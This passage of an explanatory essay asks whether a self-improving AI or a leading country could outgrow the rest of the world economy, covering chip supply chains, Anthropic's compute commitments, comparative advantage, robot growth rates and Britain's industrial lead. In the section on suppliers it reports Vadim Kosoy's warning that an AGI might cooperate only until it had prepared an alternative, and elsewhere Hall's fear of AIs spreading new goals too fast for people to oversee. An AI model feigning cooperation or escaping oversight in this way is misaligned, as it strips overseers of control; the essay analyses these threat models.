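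A better model also brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips and data for the next one. This revenue loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak, but it is slower, and part of every gain goes to customers and chipmakers.

### One laboratory or many

A self-improvement loop inside one company differs from one that runs through the whole industry. Engelbart's team got most of its progress from outside, and AI companies still learn a lot from each other's papers, products and former employees.

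Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none of them could cross it alone. For example, if each unit of improvement at either of two identical laboratories leads to only 0.6 of a unit in that laboratory's next generation, the loop would die out at each laboratory on its own. But if each unit also leads to 0.5 of a unit at the other laboratory, and both start with one unit, each has 1.1 units in the next generation, 1.21 in the one after that, and so on. If either laboratory stopped sharing, progress at both would eventually fade.

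Hanson expected something close to this in 2008, with fast growth coming from a community of builders and no single winner. A company that hides its discoveries keeps its lead for longer, but if its rivals do the same, it loses the improvements it would have gained from them. Secrecy makes more sense once a company's own loop is above the threshold, because the company can then keep accelerating without the others.

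Burtsev also warns that rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop is self-sustaining. With enough money, chips and staff, a company can improve its models very quickly even if each improvement adds little to the next. A loop may also cross the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up, since growth is slow at first when the loop's strength is just above 1. Telling these cases apart would require measuring how much each generation of models contributes to the next, which is why Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running models for research.

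### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, because growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources are limited, and intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

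There is a lot of evidence that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that doubling chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Even so, r was roughly 5, because density doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled about four times. Chip research did not explode, because its researchers were people, whose number doesn't double when chips get twice as good. Rising difficulty is already part of r, as the exponent β, so it stops an explosion only if it outweighs the gain in research effort.

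Naam made a similar objection with a calculation, which Gwern quotes. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure can't be right, because if the team could design a mind twice as intelligent as itself, an AI with twice the team's ability should be able to design one √2 times as intelligent as the AI, or about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. On the same assumptions, the next two designs reach about 3.4 and 3.7 times the team's intelligence, and the series levels off at 4. Naam was therefore right that these assumptions rule out an explosion, although each AI would be more intelligent than the one before.

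Physical limits rule out endless growth, but they may be far away. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate, it does about 6 × 10^23 operations in its first twenty years. Developers have used more than 10^26 operations to train leading models, at least 150 times as many. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore be about seven doublings more efficient than today's. The comparison is rough, because the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way and evolution did some of the brain's learning in advance. Still, it doesn't suggest that software efficiency is close to its limit.

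How fast intelligence grows depends on the scale used to measure it. Each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of points on the Epoch index, which looks like slow growth. But if every 4.5 points doubled the useful research an AI could do, steady growth in points would sustain the loop. Thorstad's observation matters only if research ability also grows slowly, and the figures from Anthropic suggest that so far it does.

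Bottlenecks are Thorstad's best objection, because the evidence on experiments is so unclear. His demand for strong evidence is also reasonable. Every estimate of r comes from a period when people did most of the research, and nobody can be sure that r would stay the same after software had become a thousand times more efficient. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. They expect it to turn into an S-shaped curve, with progress accelerating and then levelling off, but they add that nobody knows at what point friction would begin to slow it.

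Thorstad's arguments are therefore much stronger against endless acceleration than against a short burst. If r were 1.2 for seven doublings and then collapsed, software would still become 128 times as efficient in about two and a half years. That might change which company or country was ahead.

### What experts expect

Several of the best-known forecasts concern the self-improvement loop that would have to come before one AI could outgrow everyone else, but none concerns that outcome itself. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help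 would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Researchers who work on self-improving AI disagree too. In Der Spiegel (2026), Jeff Clune compares the field to image generation ten years ago, when the pictures were poor but about to become strikingly realistic. He thinks solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the subject at Stanford and was about to join OpenAI, told the magazine that improving AI software still depends on people.

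The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A main reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. That is good evidence about the parts of AI research that consist of thinking, but a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks and thousands of chips.

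The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median estimate of 2040. But he also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Fifteen months earlier, METR's experts had given a 20 per cent chance to a much milder outcome, a threefold increase in the growth of effective computing power.

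## Advanced chips: what an AI must buy from the rest of the economy

A laboratory that automated all its AI research would still have to get its chips from other companies. Advanced chips are among the hardest things people make, and no company or country can make them alone, so they are a demanding test of whether an AI could ever do without the rest of the economy.

### From design to data centre

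Nvidia's Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do its arithmetic. Nvidia's engineers design it with software from a few specialist companies, mainly Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia has no factory that could make the chip, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC uses light to print transistor patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that can print with it. Inside each machine, a laser made by the German company Trumpf hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Lenses would absorb this light, so mirrors from Zeiss, another German company, direct it. A machine has about 100,000 parts, and ASML has more than 40,000 employees and about 5,000 suppliers.

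Making a chip takes a thousand or more steps, and printing accounts for only some of them. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, where machines repeatedly coat, etch, clean and measure it. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 37 per cent would survive (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If each step ruined one in ten thousand, 90 per cent would survive. TSMC's more than 80,000 employees use much of their skill to find and remove the causes of such faults.

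The processor also needs very fast memory beside it. Only three companies make this memory at the leading edge: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC mounts the processor and eight stacks of memory chips on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. In 2023 and 2024, a shortage of packaging capacity limited sales of Nvidia's AI chips.

The finished chip needs electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips uses 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and each chip's share is about twice what an average American home uses. Supplying that power takes turbines, transformers and power lines, each with its own chain of suppliers.

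New chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. A factory in Japan for older types of chip took a little under three years from the start of construction.

A burst of self-improvement could be over before such a factory opened. In the earlier example with returns to research of 1.2, software became about a thousand times as efficient in 2.9 years. Even if the laboratory had ordered its own chip factory on the first day, it would have had to run the whole burst on other companies' chips. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky observed that this kind of delay keeps the world stable. He thought a laboratory result that is 50 per cent better is just another news story when using it requires a new factory, but could set off an international military crisis if factories could be rebuilt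 instantly.

AI could probably shorten the delay, since some of it is planning and waiting for decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI had its first large data centre running 122 days after work began, far faster than usual. But xAI used an existing building, and a data centre is mostly assembled from things that other companies have already made.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in autumn 2026, it had to disclose how much it expected to buy from others. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by 2 November the company had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of just under $17 billion a quarter.

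The total soon rose to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing or borrowing to pay its suppliers.

Anthropic will own very little of what it is paying for, because it rents its chips, buildings and power, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started. It arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and some of its power agreements run for 20 years. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and put them in dedicated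 sites, the first of which opened in 2026. This gives it more control, but others still make the chips and run the sites.

Anthropic can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it could keep operating if any one of them stopped supplying it. But TSMC makes the main processors for all four. Anthropic told investors that it relies on a handful of companies, mainly East Asian, for its chips and memory (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*).

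Many of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. At least $389.9 billion of the commitments are to Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). All four develop their own AI models, and Anthropic owes them much of the money no matter how little computing it uses.

### The case against self-sufficiency

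Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, argued that people who think about the future expect too much self-sufficiency. Human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, and Hanson suspects that this is why people imagine space colonies, miniature factories and self-improving AIs as similarly self-sufficient. Yet people became rich by depending on specialists all over the world.

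Hanson wrote that one small group could outgrow everyone else through a new technology only under two conditions. The group would have to be able to keep improving the technology without advances from elsewhere, and the technology would have to be enough by itself to let the group take over. He knew of no technology that had met both conditions. AI software might meet the first if the improvement loop inside one laboratory becomes self-sustaining. The chip supply chain is a good reason to doubt that software alone could meet the second.

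His account of why people make this mistake doesn't show that it is one, since people can hold a correct belief for bad reasons. His figures are better evidence. When he wrote, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of economic output, and equipment for manufacturing took about 5 per cent. If that equipment became free and nothing else changed, the same resources could produce only about 5 per cent more (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05).

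Hanson makes a similar point about tractors in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a spectacular improvement in one usually makes the tractor only a little better. He treats machine intelligence as an exception, which makes sense because people's work goes into every part.

Hanson wrongly predicted that software would collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program could pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. Single language models can now do this. One program can have broad mental ability, but no single company can yet do all the work of the chip industry.

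Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that automation would spread gradually until some systems had no human operators left, and that they could run at full speed only then. Hanson agreed that automation would increase, but pointed out that an automated factory need not make its own parts. Each group could automate one kind of production and send its products to the others.

Yudkowsky offered the computer as a counterexample, since it did its hard calculations on its own processor even though sending them to a distant specialist would have cost very little. Computing has since moved closer to Hanson's view. Computers now usually send difficult questions for AI models to distant data centres with specialised chips.

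J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology, applied this reasoning to self-improvement in "Engineering Utopia", a talk at the 2008 AGI conference. According to the researcher Kaj Sotala's summary in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Hall argued that while one AI improves its own software, the rest of the economy is improving software too. The AI therefore does best to concentrate on what it does best and buy the other improvements. For example, an AI that does 1 per cent as much research as the rest of the world would need a century to reproduce what the world discovers in a year.

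Vinding adds that an AI could not simply copy the economy's knowledge, because much of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down. His example, in a passage that Sotala quotes, is workers who know how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. He thinks that most tacit knowledge can only be learned through trial and error.

Chipmaking supports him. TSMC already knew how to make the chips it planned for Arizona, but in 2023 it postponed production because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Intel used to copy its factories down to details such as the lengths of pipes, because its engineers couldn't be sure which details mattered. An AI could get around the problem in the same way, by copying a process that nobody fully understands, but it would need access to a factory where the process already worked.

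### Why a better producer still buys

It may seem that an AI would stop buying from people once it was better than them at everything. The theory of comparative advantage shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an AI controls a fixed number of chips and robots, which can spend each hour either fixing software or making valves:

| | Software fixes per hour | Valves per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 100 | 2 |
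| One person | 1 | 1 |

In an hour, a person can make one software fix or one valve, while the AI can make 100 fixes or two valves. The AI therefore gives up 50 fixes for each valve it makes, and a person gives up only one. If a valve sells for ten fixes, both gain from trading. The AI can spend an hour on software and buy ten valves instead of making two, and a person can spend an hour making a valve and buy ten fixes instead of making one.

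Both sides benefit at any price between one and 50 fixes per valve, but the price determines who gains more. At a price of *p* fixes, an hour of the AI's work buys 50/*p* times as many valves as it could make in that time, and an hour of a person's work buys *p* times as many fixes as the person could make. The two gains are equal when *p* is about seven (√50 ≈ 7.1). At a lower price, the AI gains more, so trade can widen the gap between it and people.

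If thousands of people compete to sell valves, the price of a valve may fall close to one fix. If one company makes all the valves, the price may be nearly 50 fixes. ASML is like the company that makes all the valves. An AI company that wanted better EUV machines would need ASML's knowledge and equipment, and ASML could ask for a large share of the profits. ASML could also wait a few months and make a deal with the AI company in second place.

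The example assumes that the AI's chips and robots are scarce. Suppose instead that the AI can add as many robots as it likes, and that each makes two valves an hour and costs $1 an hour for power, repairs and eventual replacement. Each valve then costs the AI 50 cents. A person who makes one valve an hour can't sell it for more than that, and 50 cents an hour isn't enough to live on. Comparative advantage guarantees that people could sell something, but not that they could live on what they earn.

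Once farmers had tractors, a horse could still pull a plough, but it cost more to keep than its work was worth. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote on how to tax them. If an AI no longer needed people's work, their income would depend on their property and political power.

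### When AIs trade with each other

Hall didn't think the advantages of trade would keep people at the centre of the economy. AIs that think much faster than people can also exchange ideas with each other much faster. In one scenario Sotala quotes, the AI community grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months.

Hall's scenario requires growth of about 3.3-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would produce the same increase in 13 years even if the software never improved. The speed of Hall's scenario is therefore not far-fetched, but the chip industry would have to keep expanding at that rate.

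Sotala illustrates why the AIs might prefer to trade with each other. To a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person one hour seems to take about six weeks, while another mind that fast could do it in what feels like an hour. Each AI would still specialise and trade, as Hanson expects, but hardly any of the trade in mental work would involve people.

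Fast thinking doesn't speed up physical work in the same way. If a wafer spends three months in the factory, the wait would feel like 250 years to such a mind. Sotala accepts that AIs might as well order manufactured goods from people. A commenter on his essay thought that this would rule out a takeover of the economy within minutes or days, and that a takeover might take several decades.

Hall's scenario involves many AIs that gain from depending on one another, as companies do, so it doesn't by itself show that one AI would outgrow everyone else. But Hall also feared that a new set of ideas could spread through the whole community of AIs in minutes, too fast for people to oversee. If the AIs were copies of one model and the new ideas gave them shared goals, they would become a single AI in the sense used here, and trade between them would be internal.

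### Turning know-how into data

Sotala thinks Vinding's argument about tacit knowledge has weakened as AI has improved. People mostly use tacit knowledge to recognise patterns, and AI is good at that. Computers learned to recognise faces better than people do without written instructions, though Vinding had given reading faces as an example of a skill that nobody could fully write down. DeepMind's AI made power use 15 per cent more efficient in Google's data centres, which engineers had already optimised heavily. DeepMind could also tell where its system lacked information, so it could ask for more sensors.

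Sotala expects other businesses to follow. If AI can run a warehouse more cheaply when it has more data, the owner has good reason to add sensors and reorganise the shelves to suit the AI. The workers' knowledge of the old arrangement then becomes obsolete, so nobody needs to extract it.

The argument is strongest for processes that repeat many times. Sotala cites a rule of thumb that a program needed about 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. A chip factory that puts 30,000 wafers a month through 1,000 steps each carries out 30 million steps in that time. With good enough sensors, it could record 10 million examples in ten days.

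Repairs are much harder to learn this way. Suppose the world has 300 EUV machines and each develops a certain fault about once a year. Collecting 10 million examples would take over 30,000 years. Current models often need far fewer examples because they already have general knowledge from earlier training, and a simulation might supply some of the examples they do need. But somebody has to see enough real faults to know whether the simulation is right.

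Sotala also assumed that sensors would have several decades to spread before AGI arrived. AI has advanced much faster, mostly by learning from text that people had already put online, while factories have changed more slowly. Foxconn, which he said was fully automating its factories, still employs hundreds of thousands of people. If AGI arrives in the next few years, much of the economy's tacit knowledge will probably still be in people's heads. An AI could then learn it by paying workers to wear cameras and explain what they are doing, which would take time but not necessarily decades.

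### How fast could robots multiply?

According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. About 4.7 million were in use, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate the number would double every eight years. Most of these robots are mechanical arms that repeat a few tasks, such as welding or lifting, in workspaces that people have set up for them.

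Several hundred million people work in manufacturing, so a robot workforce of similar size would need roughly a hundred times as many robots as there are today. That takes about 6.6 doublings. The result depends enormously on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | growth in industrial robots in 2024 | 53 years |
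| 1 year | an estimate for fully automated factories | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | a rate that Hanson thinks the whole economy could reach | 7 months |

The middle figure is from Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who estimated in 2025 that automated factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They thought much better technology could eventually cut that time to weeks or days.

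A robot working day and night can work about 8,000 hours a year. If making another robot takes 8,000 hours of robot work, including its share of the factories, mines and power stations, robots that do nothing else can double their number in a year. The doubling time halves if better designs halve the work, and gets longer if the robots also have to make other things.

However, the calculation has to include everything the robots use. Suppose they can make arms, motors and buildings but have to buy their chips from an industry that grows by 30 per cent a year. Once they have used up the spare chips, the number of robots can also grow by only 30 per cent a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years (ln 100 / ln 1.3 ≈ 17.6). More efficient chips, or robots that need fewer of them, would shorten this. The fastest estimates therefore depend on automating the hardest parts of the supply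 chain as well as the easy ones.

A single AI could grow before its robots could make everything it needed, by selling software, drug designs and entertainment and using the money to buy materials, factories and human labour. It would need people's help most at the beginning, when it had the least to offer them, and less with each doubling in size. Other companies would also get richer from this trade, and governments could tax the factories on their territory. Whether the AI outgrew those companies would depend on the prices it had to pay and on how long its rivals took to build an AI as good.

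### Needing the products without needing consent

Premise 3 of the sceptics' argument depends on the AI's need for scarce physical inputs. That need gives suppliers power over the AI only if they are able and willing to refuse to sell, and they usually sell to anyone who pays. Anthropic, for example, buys from four companies that compete with it, and its lenders have taken large risks. In November 2025 its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, yet Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind its expansion, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026.

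Suppliers do set conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of those commitments is subject to conditions or termination rights. A revenue target protects Google's money, but it wouldn't stop an AI that was both profitable and dangerous.

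Refusing to sell can work when there is only one supplier. ASML, the only supplier of EUV machines, has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government won't allow it. China has more than a billion people, a huge manufacturing industry and a strong reason to build its own, but at the end of 2025 it still had no EUV machine that produced working chips. This is the best evidence that an AI cut off from a crucial supplier could not quickly replace it, though an AI far better at research than people might be faster.

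For most goods, it is much harder to organise a refusal to sell. If one mine won't sell copper to an AI company, another will, or a trader will buy some and resell it. Suppliers also have to know they have a reason to refuse, and while an AGI was cooperating with people, its orders would look like those of any other good customer. In a comment under Sotala's essay, Vadim Kosoy warns that an AGI might cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative.

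A late refusal to sell chips may take years to have much effect, because the AI keeps the chips it already has. If a tenth of them fail each year and nobody replaces them, more than half are still running after six years. Cutting off the electricity works at once, unless the data centre has its own supply. Some sites that Anthropic plans to use will have gas-fired generators, which can run without the public grid as long as somebody keeps delivering gas.

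## Britain and the world: could one economy outgrow all others?

An AI that could buy everything it needed would still have to grow faster than everyone else for years before it overtook them. The closest historical parallel is Britain during the Industrial Revolution. Britain had about 2 per cent of the world's people and the most advanced industry, decades ahead of most rivals. Even so, it never came close to outproducing the rest of the world combined.

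### Britain's lead

Britain produced about 2.9 per cent of world output in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. Its share then fell to 8.2 per cent by 1913 and 3.2 per cent by 2001. Its share of manufacturing rose much higher, as these percentages from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* show:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
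| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Estimates of Britain's share of world industrial production are all rough. *World Capitalism*, a university lecture, puts it at 32 per cent in 1870, which means that other countries together produced more than twice as much as Britain.

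Britain lost its lead because other countries took up its methods and began to grow faster. Britain's economy grew by about 2 per cent a year both before and after 1870, while world growth rose from 0.9 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870 to 2.1 per cent between 1870 and 1913.

The British government had tried to keep those methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery into the 1840s. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789, and was soon spinning cotton by machine in Rhode Island. British mines produced about 15 times as much coal as German ones in the early 1820s, but only one and a half times as much by the early 1900s, according to figures published by Fordham University.

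Trade also helped Britain's rivals catch up. British firms sold them machines, British investors lent them money for railways, and British families bought their grain. Britain gained from this trade as well. The United States also had far more room to grow. Its population rose almost tenfold between 1820 and 1913, while Britain's roughly doubled.

The new technology did not reach everyone. Manufacturing per head fell in China and India between 1750 and 1913, according to another table from Macmillan. Europe and the United States together increased their share of world manufacturing from 23 per cent in 1750 to 86 per cent in 1900. So a group of countries that shared technology did outgrow the rest of the world in manufacturing, although no single member did. Britain also ruled India for much of this time, so the two hardly competed on equal terms.

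### When larger economies grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could let one country outgrow the others by far more than Britain did. He thinks the country that leads in AI might eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone, though he calls the argument speculative.

Suppose first that two economies grow at the same rate *g*. Then for each of them

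dY/dt = gY

where Y is output and dY/dt is how fast it is rising. Each economy multiplies by the same number every year, so their shares never change. An economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large.

After AGI, a country could spend part of its output on chips and robots that do the work of more people. Reinvestment alone would still give a steady growth rate, though probably a much higher one. But a larger economy would also have more AI researchers improving its technology, so each dollar it reinvested would produce more than the last. Its growth rate would then rise with its size. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output:

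dY/dt = aY²

The solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. Output becomes infinite when aY₀t reaches 1. For an economy half as large, aY₀t is only ½ at that moment, so its output has merely doubled.

In the table, the larger economy starts with twice the output of the smaller one and a growth rate of 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Its doubling time at that rate |
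|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 23 years |
| 20 | 5 | 1.4 | 78% | 9 years |
| 30 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% | 2.3 years |
| 33 | 200 | 2 | 99% | 12 weeks |

Nothing can grow to infinity, but the larger economy has 99 per cent of output well before that point. The larger economy pulls away whenever the growth rate keeps rising with size, so the result doesn't depend on the exact equation. A weaker effect gives the smaller economy more time to grow. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of output, the smaller economy would grow nearly twelvefold before the larger one's output became infinite.

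Size alone was no advantage in the nineteenth century. China had the largest economy in 1820, with a third of world output, but it shrank over the next fifty years. Davidson's equation can apply only to economies that have and can use the technology to turn output into labour.

### Trading blocs and embargoes

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and, under the equation, would grow faster. By the time their output became infinite, American output would have grown by only half. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

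Davidson replies that a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, he says, and he estimates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States now produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere, and if it produced eight for every three, its share would be 73 per cent. But by the estimates above, Britain's share rose eightfold only if one counts from 1500, when it was 1.1 per cent. From 1700 to 1870 it rose about threefold. A similar gain would give the United States only about half of world output, which makes this reply much weaker. His other reply is better, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and could form a bloc.

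An embargo could also cut the leader off from equipment such as ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and could regain its old output after 1.6 doublings. That would take 19 months if its economy doubled every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

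The weak point is the assumption that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the others 40. If the leader loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose one-third, the leader falls to 20 units and the others to about 27, making the leader the smaller economy. The result of an embargo would therefore depend on which side was larger and which could do without the other's products for longer.

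A winning bloc might also split. Once 51 equal members had outgrown the other 49, 26 of them could outgrow the remaining 25, and members who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that AI might help its members make promises they could not break. This risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

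### How quickly rivals can copy

The only objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that rivals can copy what the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly for this reason. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, which made such systems much easier to reproduce. Physical products are even harder to protect, because a rival can learn how a robot is built by taking just one apart.

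The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AGI would supply plenty of thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI tells German workers how to build advanced robots in an existing German factory. Those robots then build more robots in Germany, where the German government can tax them. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, the German firms may keep most of the profit.

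To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson doubts it would do so in ordinary circumstances, but thinks it might if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

How much copying helps depends on how long it takes compared with the leader's doubling time. If a rival follows the same path L years behind and output doubles every D years, the leader stays

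2^(L/D)

times ahead. German industry per head in 1900 was about where Britain's had been in 1850. At British growth rates of 2 per cent a year, a lag of fifty years is worth a factor of only 2.7. If output doubled every month, a lag of six months would be worth a factor of 64.

A leader has to stay about 6.6 doublings ahead of an otherwise equal rival to produce 99 per cent of their combined output. That takes a lead of almost seven years if output doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. Copying kept Britain from outgrowing the rest of the world largely because Britain grew slowly.

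Faster growth might also speed up copying. If rivals have AI nearly as good as the leader's, they can use it to study the leader's products, and the time they need to copy them may shrink in proportion to the doubling time. If they have only human engineers, taking a machine apart and learning to make it could still take months or years, and by then the machine would be obsolete. So the strength of this objection depends mostly on whether the leader's rivals or customers have comparable AI.

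### Limits on Earth and in space

Growth must eventually stop at the limits of technology, and once the leader reaches them, the others can catch up. But the leader may produce most of the world's output before then. In the table above, total output grows about 66-fold before the larger economy has 99 per cent of it. If energy use grew in proportion, it would rise from about 20 terawatts to about 1,300, which is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

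A smaller initial lead needs much more growth. An economy that starts with 51 per cent of total output reaches 99 per cent only after that total has grown about 1,200-fold. Energy use would then equal about a seventh of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, although more efficient technology would reduce it. Shortages of land or minerals, or public opposition, would probably stop growth earlier.

Davidson argues that resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have a billion times as much energy as anyone who stayed on Earth. If countries claimed this energy in proportion to their output, one with 90 per cent of world output would get 90 per cent of the energy and could keep its share after technology stopped improving. If the first to arrive could take everything, a country with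 60 per cent might end up with nearly all of it. Davidson leaves open which is more likely. Other countries would have strong reasons to stop the leader before then, and Davidson deliberately leaves military action out of his argument.

### How fast could the whole economy grow?

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives a reason to expect growth to stay spread out. He extends his point about tractor parts to the world economy, which he expects to improve most smoothly because it has the most parts. Between 1950 and 2003, no single technology visibly changed world growth.

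But the longer record has two large breaks. By Hanson's estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. Each new way of life grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which does not match his figures. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expects the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign.

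Farmers did outgrow everyone else. They began as a few of about 4 million hunters and gatherers, and their descendants came to make up most of humanity. But if they started as 1 per cent of the population, they needed about 6,000 years at Hanson's growth rate to catch up with the other 99 per cent. That gave neighbouring groups plenty of time to take up farming, and farmers never acted as one group with shared goals.

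The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, expects much steadier growth after AGI. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, AI can do all the work that growth depends on, given enough computing power. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do the work people do, and A is how much output each unit produces. Q also includes the energy that machines need for physical work. As Q grows, H becomes negligible, and output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows faster by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how much harder discoveries become. Restrepo concludes that there need not be a growth explosion, because that would take an explosion in computing power.

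But Restrepo's model takes the growth rate of computing power as given, and even steady growth could be very fast. If output grew 2.5-fold a year, as the stock of AI chips recently has, it would double every nine months. Suppose instead that a fixed share of output goes into making more chips and robots. As science improves technology, each chip produces more output, which pays for more chips, so the growth rate of computing power rises. Restrepo's economy then behaves much like Davidson's, so the two disagree more about what limits the supply of machines than about AGI.

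In Restrepo's equation, once people contribute a negligible amount, a single AI's share of output roughly equals its share of the world's computing power. To produce more than half of output, it would again need more than half of that computing power.

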